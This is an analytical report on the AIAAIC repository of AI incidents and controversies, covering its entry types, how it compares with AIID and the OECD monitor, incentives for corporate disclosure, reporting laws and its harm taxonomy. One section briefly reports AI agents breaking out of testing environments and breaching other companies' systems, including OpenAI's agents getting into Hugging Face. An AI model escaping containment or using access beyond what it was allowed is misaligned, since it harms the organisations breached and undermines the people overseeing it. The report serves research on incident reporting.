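# The AIAAIC repository of AI incidents and controversies, and how far its records can be relied on

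## What AIAAIC is, what it records and how an entry is made

AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies, is an independent project that keeps a public record of harms and disputes involving artificial intelligence and related technology. This record, the AIAAIC Repository, is available as a website and a Google spreadsheet. Its wide-ranging entries include one on a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft and another on industrial waste from a Microsoft data centre, both cited in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025). Teachers, journalists, policymakers and academics use the Repository. In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) surveyed by email about 50 users from organisations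 including Mozilla, University College London and CSIRO, the Australian government's research agency.

Charlie Pownall started the project in June 2019. On his DeepAI profile page, *Charlie Pownall*, he describes himself as a UK-based reputation and communications adviser who focuses on technology, health-care and professional-services companies and start-ups. The project began as a private professional exercise in understanding the reputational risks of AI, roughly the ways in which a company's use of the technology can damage its name, and later became an open resource in the public interest. This history comes from *AIAAIC Repository*, an entry in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) catalogue of AI tools, apparently in AIAAIC's own words.

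AIAAIC's vocabulary still reflects its origin. AIAAIC defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, much as a crisis-communications adviser might. An injury that nobody reported would therefore not qualify, however serious. As late as 2023, AIAAIC also sorted harms by whether they fell inside or outside the organisation responsible for the system, and the internal harms included damage to that organisation's reputation and finances.

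### Who does the work and who pays

Pownall edits the Repository with a team of contributors. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), write that the team looks for incidents itself and also processes public submissions. The spreadsheet is a live document that users can view, comment on or change, depending on their level of access.

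AIAAIC describes the Repository as independent of government and industry. Dixon and Frase write that dedicated AI incident databases depend on volunteers and private donations, but they name no donors and give no sums for AIAAIC. Abercrombie, Pownall and colleagues state that no company or government financed their work, but this covers the classification of harms that they built for AIAAIC with more than 25 volunteers, not the running of the Repository. Some of those volunteers worked in industry or government, for instance at Volkswagen's machine-learning laboratory and India's telecommunications department, but took part in a personal capacity.

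In July 2024, AIAAIC reserved "impact data and topic collections" for Premium members, according to the welcome sheet of its spreadsheet. The sentence began with "free" in brackets, so it is unclear whether Premium members paid. Agarwal and Nene encountered the same restriction that September. Readers without membership could therefore see that AIAAIC had listed a case, but not which harms the editors had assigned to it. The rest of the data was open, and AIAAIC let others copy, adapt and redistribute it under its terms. Those terms and the Premium scheme may have changed since 2024.

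### How many entries there are

Dixon and Frase counted more than 1,100 AIAAIC entries in July 2023. A year later, Abercrombie and colleagues reported more than 1,500 entries, which drew on an estimated 10,000 or more news, research, legal and other reports. In September 2024, Agarwal and Nene found 1,009 incidents and 411 issues, a total of 1,420, which is fewer than Abercrombie and colleagues had reported two months earlier.

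The Repository probably did not shrink. Besides incidents and issues, it lists systems, such as the language model GPT-4, and datasets, such as Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs for testing face recognition, according to a description by the journalist Jeremy Singer-Vine in beSpacific's *AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies initiative*. A count of everything will therefore exceed a count of incidents and issues. AIAAIC's own numbering supports this explanation. One of the entries that Agarwal and Nene consulted in early September 2024 is numbered 1724, about 300 more than their total. Systems and datasets could account for the difference, but so could numbers that the editors retired or merged. Either way, the published totals do not form a series and cannot show how fast AI harm is growing.

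### What the entry types mean

The Repository therefore has four types of entry, which are incident, issue, system and data. System and data entries are background files on a product or dataset that keeps coming up in disputes. An incident is the sudden public event described above. Since issue is a separate type from incident, it presumably covers concerns that build up without a single triggering event. AIAAIC also uses "issue" as the name of a field in every record, including incident records, for the topic at stake, such as privacy, surveillance or accountability.

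"Controversy" in the project's name is a broader term than any of these types. It means a public dispute or backlash over a system, whether or not anyone has shown a specific injury. Both incidents and issues can involve one. AIAAIC includes controversies partly because it treats secrecy about a system as a problem in itself.

### From report to entry

Anybody can propose an entry through AIAAIC's web form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, which was still open in November 2025. Submitters give their real name and an email address, which AIAAIC promises to keep confidential, and describe what happened, when it happened or escalated, where it began and where it spread. The form also asks for the actual or potential impact, the organisations affected, the system, its developer or operator, and the topic, but it has no separate question about the people harmed.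 Finally, submitters must supply links to trustworthy coverage, which can be news, commentary, research, investigations or audits. Abercrombie and colleagues add legal dockets to this list, while Dixon and Frase mention only media reports.

According to the form, the editors are most interested in two kinds of case: those with demonstrable harm, and those where the real or perceived opacity of a system, or of how its owner governs it, contributed to a backlash. So a submitter who can document a dispute over secrecy doesn't also need to show harm.

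Dixon and Frase list six steps that follow: detect, assess, classify, summarise, approve, publish. The editors decide whether to include a report mainly at the "assess" step, where they weigh its relevance, impact, credibility and volume. The paper gives no thresholds for these tests. Relevance presumably means a real connection to AI, an algorithm or automation. Volume presumably means the amount of coverage, which would favour stories the press has already taken up. Impact is the closest to a test of harm, but the form's phrase "actual or potential" suggests that the harm need not have happened yet.

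AIAAIC's exclusion list, as Dixon and Frase saw it in 2023, covered geopolitical issues, legislation and standards, quantum computing, artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) and artificial superintelligence (AI that far exceeds them). The list may have changed since. Dixon and Frase suppose that AIAAIC left out the last two because they are hypothetical. This fits the rest of the design, since the repository is built on reported events rather than forecasts.

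Their description also calls for some caution because Frase sits on the board of the organisation behind the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC's closest counterpart. Nothing in the account of AIAAIC's steps looks slanted, but it is an outsider's summary of rules that AIAAIC keeps in its own user guide and can revise at any time.

Each finished entry is a row in the spreadsheet with a link to a fuller description on the website. By 2024 the row had fields for an identification number, a headline, the entry type, dates, country, sector, deployer, developer, system name, technology, purpose, media trigger, issues, transparency and harms. An earlier version, which Turri and Dzombak (2023) compared with other databases in *Why We Need to Know More*, gave only the year as the date and had a single operator field instead of separate fields for deployer and developer. Summarising is one of the six steps,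 but the summary appears on the linked page, not in the spreadsheet. Agarwal and Nene's complaint that AIAAIC has no summary field is therefore true of the spreadsheet but misleading about the Repository as a whole.

### Where AIID and the OECD draw the line

The AI Incident Database (AIID) began in May 2018 and opened to the public in November 2020. The Responsible AI Collaborative edits it, with sponsorship from UL Research Institutes, a safety-science organisation. Like AIAAIC, it relies on what Dixon and Frase call citizen reporting, in which the public, journalists and watchdogs supply the cases and no law requires companies to disclose anything. It counts incidents, and its editors attach as many news reports to each one as they find. In September 2023 it held 2,813 reports on 547 incidents.

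In the AI Incident Database (AIID), an incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Two years after the database launched, its editors had a backlog of submissions that did not meet this definition but still seemed worth keeping, so McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed a second tier called "issues" in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*. The database defines an issue as an alleged harm "that has yet to occur or be detected". An example would be a security flaw that nobody has exploited.

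AIID and AIAAIC define "issue" differently. In AIID, an issue is a harm that has not yet happened or has not yet been noticed. AIAAIC does not use harm to distinguish its entry types, and its issues may well concern damage that people say they have already suffered. Adding AIAAIC's 411 issues to AIID's would therefore produce a meaningless total.

The fields of the two databases differ in the same way. AIID focuses on victims and records the parties allegedly harmed or nearly harmed, for which AIAAIC has no column. AIAAIC focuses on the system and the argument over it, and records transparency, the system's purpose and the technology involved, which AIID's basic record lacks.

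In practice, what AIID includes is less clear-cut than its definition suggests. The AI Incident Database concedes that computer scientists and philosophers have never agreed on what AI is, and its editors accept or reject reports under a growing body of rules. An August 2026 version of its editorial guide tells contributors to seek editorial review of unclear cases rather than guess.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) uses software to find and classify most of its cases from the news, and in September 2024 it took no submissions from the public. It sorts events into incidents, where harm has happened, and hazards, where harm could plausibly follow. A public controversy alone doesn't qualify as either. But the link between the AI system and the harm can be indirect, which greatly widens the range of events that count.

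### One entry: the Memphis turbines

In the summer of 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was training its models on 100,000 Nvidia processors at a new data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Local health and environmental advocates told health officials in a letter that the company was running gas turbines there without authorisation and polluting the air. On 28 August CNBC published Kolodny's report (2024), *Elon Musk's xAI accused of worsening Memphis smog with unauthorized gas turbines*. According to the report, Memphis already had a serious smog problem, and the American Lung Association had given the county an F for air quality. Futurism then published an article that credited CNBC and quoted the letter.

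AIAAIC had an entry within ten days. Agarwal and Nene consulted it on 7 September under the number AIAAIC1724, and the words in its web address, "xai accused of worsening memphis smog", follow CNBC's headline closely. Most of the fields would have been easy to fill from the coverage. The country was the United States, xAI had built the system and was running it, and the purpose was model training. Harm was harder to record because the editors had only an accusation, about a place whose air was bad before xAI arrived.

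A strict harm rule would probably have excluded the case. Dixon and Frase describe an AI incident as an event in which someone suffers harm directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. Whatever the evidence on injury, the turbines don't meet that definition, because the fumes came from a power supply and not from anything a model did. Agarwal and Nene argue that it is inaccurate to record the smog as an AI incident because it was not the outcome of any AI application. They are right that the same turbines would have polluted the air just as much if they had powered a steelworks.

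The OECD and the AI Incident Database (AIID) also recorded the case. OECD's *Elon Musk's xAI Faces Environmental Backlash Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines* (2024) files it as an AI incident, on the grounds that xAI installed the turbines specifically to train AI, so the use of an AI system indirectly led to environmental harm. Software wrote that reasoning, and the OECD does not present the monitor's output as its official view, so it carries limited weight as an interpretation of the OECD's definition. AIID's editors accepted the case as *Incident 1144*, which lists 33 turbines against a permit for 15, with reported emissions of nitrogen oxide and formaldehyde over a predominantly Black neighbourhood. Their entry probably came months after AIAAIC's, since it is numbered 1144 and AIID held only 759 incidents in September 2024.

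## Why AIAAIC counts controversies and presses for disclosure

AIAAIC campaigns for openness as well as collecting cases. Influence's *Getting to grips with AI black boxes* (2021) presented the Repository to public relations professionals as one part of that campaign. The Repository then listed more than 700 "negative events" going back to 2012, as of August 2021. According to the article, AIAAIC believes that everyone should know when a system is assessing, nudging, instructing or coercing them, and should understand how it works and what effect it has. AIAAIC also believes that people should have information clear and timely enough to make their own decisions about the system.

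AIAAIC presses for disclosure largely on behalf of people who did not choose the system that affects them. A job applicant, for example, cannot contest a score without knowing that software produced one. The AI Incident Database was built out of a different concern, that companies keep repeating mistakes because nobody maintains a collective record of AI failures, whereas aviation became safe by studying every accident. That purpose requires records of failures that engineers can learn from. AIAAIC also seeks cases where the complaint is that outsiders cannot tell what a system does.

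### How secrecy leads to controversy

An organisation that admits a problem with its system may face lawsuits, lost business and bad press. Abercrombie and colleagues argue that it therefore has little incentive to do so unless a law or reporting standard requires it. They add that channels for user complaints are often hard to find and slow, and that the companies running them have no interest in publishing the complaints. The result is what they call an "information vacuum", in which the public knows that AI is widely used but not what damage it does.

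Outsiders supply some of the missing information. *Influence* lists researchers, employee leaks, hackers, freedom-of-information requests, public inquiries and lawsuits among the ways a system's workings become public. AIAAIC collects what emerges by these routes, so its editors have nothing to link to if nobody exposes a problem.

Exposure often starts a dispute before anyone can prove an injury. Suppose a leaked memo shows that a police force has been secretly using face recognition. The evidence of any wrongful arrests may exist only in the force's own files. A database that required proof of harm would have to leave the case out, so organisations could lower their chance of being listed by withholding more information. Counting controversies removes that advantage. AIAAIC's practice is consistent with this reasoning, since its submission form includes backlashes over opacity alongside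 demonstrable harm. Users of the spreadsheet could also filter entries by "transparency type", according to AIAAIC's description in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*.

The project's origin may be another reason, although this is an inference. A controversy over a system can damage a company even if the critics turn out to be wrong, so it is worth recording for someone studying reputational risk. The Influence article still named incident response and crisis plans among the uses of the Repository. A broad record therefore suited both people who wanted to hold companies to account and people who advised those companies.

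Disclosure would not remove every kind of opacity. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that deep neural networks are opaque partly because nobody can adequately explain them. A company can reveal that it uses such a network, and what happened when the network failed, without being able to say why it gave a particular answer. AIAAIC wants people to know when a system is in use and to understand how it works, and the second demand is therefore harder to meet. Abercrombie and colleagues also suggest that the information vacuum has probably made the public more sceptical of AI. This is the weakest step in their argument, since people could equally distrust AI because they have read so much about its failures.

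### Does a broad record inflate the count?

A database that mixes proven injuries with criticism can make AI look more harmful than it is. Publicity can also raise the number of entries. A company with vocal critics may have more entries than one whose victims stay quiet, and campaigners can help create an entry by starting a public dispute.

AIAAIC's wording makes the problem worse because it covers disputes over opacity that is merely perceived. A company that had published everything could still qualify if its critics believed otherwise. AIAAIC's taxonomy of harms also includes a breach of ethics, values or norms, which may be "actual or perceived", so being criticised comes close to counting as having done harm under this heading.

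AIAAIC divides its entries into incidents and issues, but this does little to answer the objection. It defines an incident by its suddenness and publicity, so a death and a week of angry news coverage can both count as incidents.

The taxonomy labels each harm "actual" or "potential", which would let a reader set aside harm reported only as likely. But annotators choose the label based on what the sources state, so an injury reported in error would still be labelled "actual". Ordinary readers also could not have used the label to filter a count in 2024, because of the Premium restriction.

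The AI Incident Database (AIID) also records public allegations without determining whether every factual claim is true. But all of its entries involve alleged harm or near harm, while AIAAIC entries need not.

Researchers who reuse the records do not always separate incidents from controversies either. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) assembled 9,001 incidents from AIAAIC, AIID and the OECD's monitor to study harm. They checked only the OECD's records for whether harm had occurred, reasoning that AIAAIC and AIID curate incidents directly. The dataset may therefore include AIAAIC controversies in which nobody had shown any harm. AIAAIC's breadth helps researchers find cases, but it makes the records a poor basis for counting them.

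### Mandatory and voluntary reporting in hospitals and cars

If organisations don't report incidents because nothing requires them to, reports should rise sharply wherever reporting is mandatory. Dixon and Frase offer two relevant comparisons from other sectors.

New York State requires hospitals to report adverse events, and its system recorded 11,028 of them between 1998 and 2003. Over a similar period, the Joint Commission, a national accreditation body, received 176 reports from the state through its voluntary system. The mandatory total is about 63 times as large, but the two systems counted different things. The Joint Commission asked for "sentinel events", meaning death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. New York's "adverse events" is a looser term and probably included many milder cases. A fair test would compare only events serious enough for both systems, but Dixon and Frase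 do not give that figure.

Their second comparison concerns car crashes. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, investigated 42 crashes between 2016 and 2021 that probably involved driver-assistance systems. In 2021 it ordered manufacturers and operators to report such crashes, and it recorded 522 between July 2021 and May 2023. The two counts are not directly comparable, because investigating a crash takes far more work than recording one, and the regulator presumably knew of many earlier crashes that it never investigated. The order also covered automated driving systems, and cars with either technology were becoming more common.

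The gaps are wide enough that a reporting duty probably explains some of the difference, and they are in the direction AIAAIC would expect. They don't establish how many AI incidents companies keep to themselves, or whether mandatory reports make people safer. Dixon and Frase credit New York's data with helping to reduce operations on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body, which fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, but a drop of eight cases in one year could easily be chance.

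### What companies tell investors

Newer evidence concerns AI directly. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) started with 1,389 incidents from AIID, not AIAAIC, and matched 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the United States. It then searched each company's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, from the 12 months after the incident. The filings specifically identified four of the 307 incidents (1.3%) and mentioned three more only through a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit or an investigation. For 278, the filings discussed the same kind of technology or harm only in general terms. The search found nothing related to the remaining 22.

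Most of the few incidents that companies acknowledged had cost them money or involved courts and regulators. Zillow, a property company, reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise, its self-driving car business. This fits AIAAIC's claim about incentives, but it also fits a more innocent explanation. Companies must tell investors what a reasonable investor would consider important, and most AI incidents are financially trivial to a company the size of Alphabet. Chincholikar and Chawla stress that their figures do not show any company broke a rule. They also left out press releases, company blogs and earnings calls, where a company might have admitted the same problem.

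Allmendinger and colleagues found a similar result with a dataset that includes AIAAIC's records. Of the 1,901 incidents they could match to filings before and after the event, the companies had reported 33, or 1.7%. The two studies do not independently confirm each other, because both draw on AIID, and a few companies, above all Alphabet and Meta, dominate both samples.

Allmendinger and colleagues compared the type of risk behind each incident with the types the company had disclosed in its filings. The filings covered 67% of system failures, which include errors, malfunctions and security holes, but only 2% of incidents that damaged democratic processes, the distribution of power or the information people rely on.

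In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already warned investors about that type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but Alphabet's filings mentioned no such risk before or afterwards. Harm to the public at large rarely gives any one person a claim against the company, so it seldom becomes a cost that investors need to know about.

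This supports AIAAIC's breadth better than anything in its own statements. Damage to press freedom or public debate is hard to document as an injury to a particular person, and it often reaches the public as a controversy. Companies almost never volunteer it in their filings. A database that left out controversies would therefore be weakest on the same harms that companies disclose least.

Companies evidently will disclose more without a new duty. The share of incidents whose risk type was missing from filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, although the SEC had declined to adopt any AI-specific rule. But companies mostly added general warnings, and only 1% of the incidents led a company to revise its filings in a way that referred to the case. Disclosure duties have limits as well. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on cybersecurity, where SEC guidance in 2011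 led companies to warn of attacks whether or not they were particularly exposed. The warnings then became a poorer guide to which companies would suffer a breach.

### Voluntary disclosures in 2026

Both studies leave out private companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Allmendinger and colleagues link OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

Some AI companies have publicly disclosed failures, which somewhat weakens the claim that they have little incentive to admit problems. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, describes AI agents that broke out of testing environments and got into other companies' systems. People learned of such incidents partly through AI firms' public disclosures.

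Staying silent may have been risky for developers, though. GovAI also names as sources independent researchers, government evaluators and the firms that AI agents had breached. A developer that expects someone else to publish has a reason to go first. This is a guess about motive, but it suggests that voluntary disclosure works best where outsiders already know part of what happened.

Voluntary disclosure also lets the company decide how much to investigate. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, a voluntary investigation produced concrete lessons. But according to GovAI, the investigation's limited scope left important questions unanswered.

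### What the law now requires, and who sees the reports

California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. Since January 2026, the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services. The law defines these incidents largely in terms of death, bodily injury or catastrophic risk, which presumably explains why a break-in at another company did not qualify.

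The public might not have learned much from a report anyway, because SB 53 exempts such reports from California's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. Readers will be able to see roughly how many incidents developers reported, but not which company's model was involved, what it did or whom it affected.

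In the European Union, OpenAI did notify the authorities about Hugging Face. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. GovAI objects that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

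The Act separately requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that providers need not tell the public. In 2026, EU lawmakers moved to postpone the high-risk rules for most such systems until December 2027, so this duty may apply to few companies so far.

The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. In December 2025 The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, called for a national database where companies could report them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025).

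Confidential reports can still help a regulator spot a dangerous pattern, and companies may be franker in them when the press will not see them. But publicity can also change how companies behave. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. They also cite a case in which AI providers narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after independent auditors published them, although the companies did not have to disclose anything themselves.

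GovAI's proposed reforms would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, require independent investigation of sufficiently serious cases, and share the lessons across the industry. AIAAIC goes further and asks that the people a system affects be able to find out about it themselves.

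## How AIAAIC classifies harm, and how consistently

In July 2024 Abercrombie, Pownall and fourteen co-authors published a taxonomy of harms so that AIAAIC could describe the damage done by each system in the same terms across all the Repository's entries. The taxonomy lists and defines harms, and annotators pick those that fit a case.

AIAAIC's old scheme divided harms into those inside and those outside the responsible organisation, so a wrongful arrest and a polluted river came under the same heading. Abercrombie and colleagues write that the Repository was becoming difficult to manage because of the limits of this scheme and the new harms from generative AI and emotion recognition, which is software that infers feelings from faces or voices.

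### Why the taxonomy leaves out causes and risks

The new taxonomy covers only harms. It is meant to be usable by people without technical training and to work for any technology. "Bodily injury" means the same thing whether a robot arm or a chatbot's medical advice caused it, whereas a list of causes would need new items as new technologies appeared.

Pownall also defends the distinction between risk and harm on political grounds. *Risks vs. Harms* (Pownall and Kanayama, 2025) argues that companies can use talk of risk to draw attention away from damage their systems have already done. Pownall and Kanayama object to a Microsoft taxonomy that lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, because a missing fail-safe causes no harm until something goes wrong. They also complain that the International AI Safety Report, written for the 2025 AI summit in Paris, described AIAAIC's list as a taxonomy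 of hazards.

AIAAIC's harm taxonomy does not cleanly separate harms from risks. Annotators can mark a harm as "potential", which is close to what most people mean by a risk. The definition of pollution includes potential pollution, and over-reliance on a system counts as a harm partly because of what it might lead to.

### How the working group built it

More than 25 volunteers joined through an open call from June 2023 and met at least once a fortnight. They worked by rough consensus, a practice from internet engineering in which a group can go ahead once it has dealt with objections, even if some members still disagree. They began with the email survey of Repository users, some of whom were members of the group. They then read existing taxonomies and human-rights charters, wrote a draft, and collected comments from experts at universities, news publishers and non-governmental organisations.

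Testing ran from February to April 2024. The volunteers picked 39 incidents from the Repository, either at random or because the cases clearly differed, and labelled them in nine rounds. An online tool showed them where their labels disagreed, and they revised the definitions week by week to make the labels more consistent.

This produced more than 1,000 annotations, or about 26 per incident. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) reused 816 annotations from the last weeks of testing. In its data, each annotation pairs one harm with one group of people affected, so a single volunteer could produce several for the same incident, and the number of people who judged each incident may have been fewer than 26. The 39 incidents were less than 3% of the entries the Repository then held.

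### Nine types of harm

The taxonomy defines harm as physical, psychological or other damage to third parties from the use of an AI, algorithmic or automated system. It groups 69 specific harms into nine broad types.

| Harm type | Specific harms | A plain example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 4 | A company clones an actor's voice without permission |
| Physical | 4 | A driverless car hits a pedestrian |
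| Psychological | 11 | A teenager becomes addicted to a video feed |
| Reputational | 2 | A chatbot falsely calls someone a criminal |
| Financial and business | 7 | Faulty screening software costs an applicant a job |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 11 | A welfare algorithm wrongly stops a family's benefits |
| Societal and cultural | 15 | Fabricated articles crowd out real news |
| Political and economic | 7 | A faked call from a politician tells people not to vote |
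| Environmental | 8 | A data centre causes a local water shortage |

An incident can involve any number of these harms, including several of the same type. Similar harms can also appear under different types. For example, a decline in one person's health is a physical harm, but damage to a community's health is a societal one.

The taxonomy's category names can mislead anyone who doesn't check the definitions. "Sexualisation" is defined as sexual interest in a technology, so a fake nude image would fit better under dehumanisation and objectification, or under harassment.

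Annotators also mark each harm as actual if the public sources explicitly state that it has occurred, or potential if they indicate or suggest that it is reasonably likely to occur. There is no severity scale, so a bruise and a broken spine can both be recorded as actual bodily injury.

### Classifying a wrongful arrest

Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed, after facial recognition software misidentified her. According to OECD's *Pregnant Woman Wrongfully Arrested After Faulty Facial Recognition Match in Detroit* (2023), a short machine-written summary, she suffered physical and emotional harm and sued the city for false arrest. AIAAIC's editors would have read fuller coverage and may have chosen different labels, but the summary is enough to try out the rules.

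Three harms are actual. Loss of the right to liberty and security clearly applies because it covers arbitrary arrest. Bodily injury best fits the physical harm because it includes pain and illness, while the main alternative, personal health deterioration, requires a decline over time. The emotional harm belongs under the psychological type, but the specific label is a judgement call. "Anxiety/depression" is a more cautious choice than "trauma", which requires a severe and lasting shock that the summary does not describe.

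Discrimination is harder to label. Woodruff is Black, and the summary mentions that the technology is especially prone to errors with people of colour, but it does not state that bias caused this match. The nearest label is "potential", even though the arrest is over and any discrimination in it has already happened. Neither of AIAAIC's two labels clearly fits a harm that may have happened but has not been proved. Loss of due process and damage to Woodruff's reputation raise the same problem, and "potential" is again the nearest label.

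A generous annotator could also add a potential political harm, because the case might weaken trust in the police. They could add a societal harm too, because critics may see the case as a breach of ethical standards, and a perceived breach is enough for that harm. The definition of autonomy loss includes being unable to pursue one's goals. This applies to anyone who is detained, but reading it so broadly would add an autonomy harm to every arrest. Nothing in the summary points to financial or environmental harm.

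Annotators in the 2024 tests also recorded who was harmed. Woodruff fits the definition of a "subject", a person whom a system targets and who has little control over it. She also belongs to a "vulnerable group", a category that includes women and ethnic minorities. In the data that Vei and colleagues analysed, "users" and "vulnerable groups" had the most annotations. "Subjects" had few or none under almost every type of harm, which is surprising because the definition covers patients, students, employees and immigrants. The volunteers probably recorded many of these people as "users" or "vulnerable groups" instead.

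### Measuring agreement

Careful annotators could easily differ over Woodruff's case, so the working group's tool calculated a score for each incident, Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Expected disagreement is the disagreement that chance alone would produce, given how often the annotators used each label. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

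Suppose two annotators decide whether each of ten incidents involved a physical harm. They both choose yes for four incidents, both choose no for another four, and disagree on the other two. Observed disagreement is 2/10, or 0.20. Their 20 labels comprise ten yeses and ten noes. For any one label, 10 of the other 19 are the opposite, so the expected disagreement between two labels drawn at random is 10/19, or 0.526. Alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.526, or about 0.62.

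Now suppose the harm is rare. The annotators both choose no for eight incidents and again split on two. They still agree 80% of the time, but 18 of the 20 labels are now no, so expected disagreement falls to 0.19 and alpha is about −0.06. Most of AIAAIC's 69 harms will be absent from most incidents, so the working group was sensible to use alpha rather than simple percentage agreement, which would greatly overstate how consistently annotators apply the taxonomy.

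AIAAIC did not publish the results. Abercrombie and colleagues called alpha a "clear KPI" (key performance indicator) and expected the average to rise towards 1 as the taxonomy improved. But their paper and its appendix contain no alpha values, and neither does the later study by Vei and colleagues, who had the raw annotations. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how well the volunteers agreed, or whether agreement improved over the nine rounds.

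Other projects have reported their annotators' agreement scores. *HarmPot* (2024) describes a scheme for rating how much harm social media posts could cause. In the first test, with three annotators per item, the agreement score was only 0.25. It rose to 0.53 after the team clarified its guidelines and merged overlapping categories, such as race, ethnicity and nationality, which became "descent". AIAAIC's volunteers revised and retested in much the same way, so their agreement may well have improved too. But 0.53 is still low, and the HarmPot team decided not to try to raise it further.

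A closer comparison is *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children. Two coders independently labelled 150 of them, and their agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed. This gives some support to AIAAIC's decision to classify harms but not causes. The study treats findings as provisional if they depend on codes with an alpha below the conventional 0.80. AIAAIC's harm labels deserve the same caution until their alpha is known.

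### Traces of the rewriting

Vei and colleagues describe the annotations as validated and consensus-based, although the category names in their data look inconsistent. The data contain separate "psychological" and "emotional & psychological" types, as well as near-duplicates such as "loss of human rights and freedoms" and "loss/violation of human rights and freedoms". Most likely, the volunteers renamed categories during testing and the old names stayed in the data.

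Some harms also moved between categories. Dignity loss, for example, appears under the psychological headings in the test data but under human rights in the published taxonomy. Anyone counting harms by type would get different totals from the two versions, even if no judgment about any incident had changed.

The data contain no environmental harm type. Either the volunteers had not yet added it to the tool, or no incident seemed to fit it. AIAAIC therefore probably did little testing of its eight environmental harms before publishing them. These include pollution, the label that best fits the Memphis turbines.

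### Limits the authors admit

Abercrombie and colleagues concede that nobody outside the working group had tested the taxonomy. People who have spent months arguing over a definition know what it is supposed to mean, so even a high alpha from the group would be weak evidence of how well newcomers would agree.

They also admit that the work took hundreds of hours and may not be sustainable. They propose opening annotation to the public as a citizen science project. This would spread the labour, but the taxonomy has not been tested with members of the public as annotators.

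They reply to the concern about overlap that similar harms under different types are distinct concepts. This is clear enough for personal and public health, but harder to apply to a report that software has replaced 50 translators, which fits both "livelihood loss" under the financial type and "job loss" under the societal one. An annotator can choose both, so overlap need not cause an error, but it does raise the number of harms per incident. Other taxonomies have the same problem. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that overlapping categories lead reasonable people to classify the same incident differently. They consider it an open question whether any taxonomy can avoid overlap without becoming too coarse to be useful.

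Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that the taxonomy could oversimplify harm. Too few categories could hide how serious a harm is, and filing an event beside many others can make it look routine. They respond that the taxonomy will keep evolving. But Sidhu and colleagues warn that continual revision makes it harder to compare incidents over time, and AIAAIC would have to relabel its old entries after each change to keep them comparable.

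The taxonomy has apparently changed since 2024. The 2024 paper presented its list as the first version, and Vei and colleagues refer to a version 1.7. In September 2026, *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) still listed harm among what AIAAIC records, along with risk, sector, system and governance, but did not specify a version of the taxonomy. It is unclear whether the Repository uses version 1.7, or whether the editors have relabelled older cases.

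AIAAIC has also changed what counts as an incident. Its 2025 definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, requires that the event "causes or potentially causes harm". *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) still quotes the older wording, which had no such condition. This condition excludes only events that were never likely to cause harm, and it may not apply to entries that AIAAIC classes as issues.

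### Why AIAAIC and AIID harms do not match

Dixon and Frase complain that AIAAIC and AIID define harm differently, which makes the two hard to compare. Abercrombie and colleagues agree that the outputs are inconsistent. They suggest that their taxonomy could help build the shared reporting system that Dixon and Frase want, but AIID would first have to adopt it or translate its own labels into it.

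AIID hosts several taxonomies, including one from CSET that Frase helped to create. According to AIID, the CSET taxonomy counts only harm directly linked to an AI system's behaviour, a condition the Memphis turbines did not meet. AIAAIC requires only that the harm result from a system's use, and the system can be an ordinary algorithm. Matching "physical harm" in one scheme to "physical harm" in the other would not remove that difference.

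AIID also does not apply CSET's definition consistently across its own records. Some of its incidents do not meet the definition, and only 214 had CSET labels in 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). AIAAIC and CSET disagree about the definition. Sidhu and colleagues argue that conflicting definitions cause friction, whereas several taxonomies can usefully coexist because they answer different questions.

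### Classification by language model

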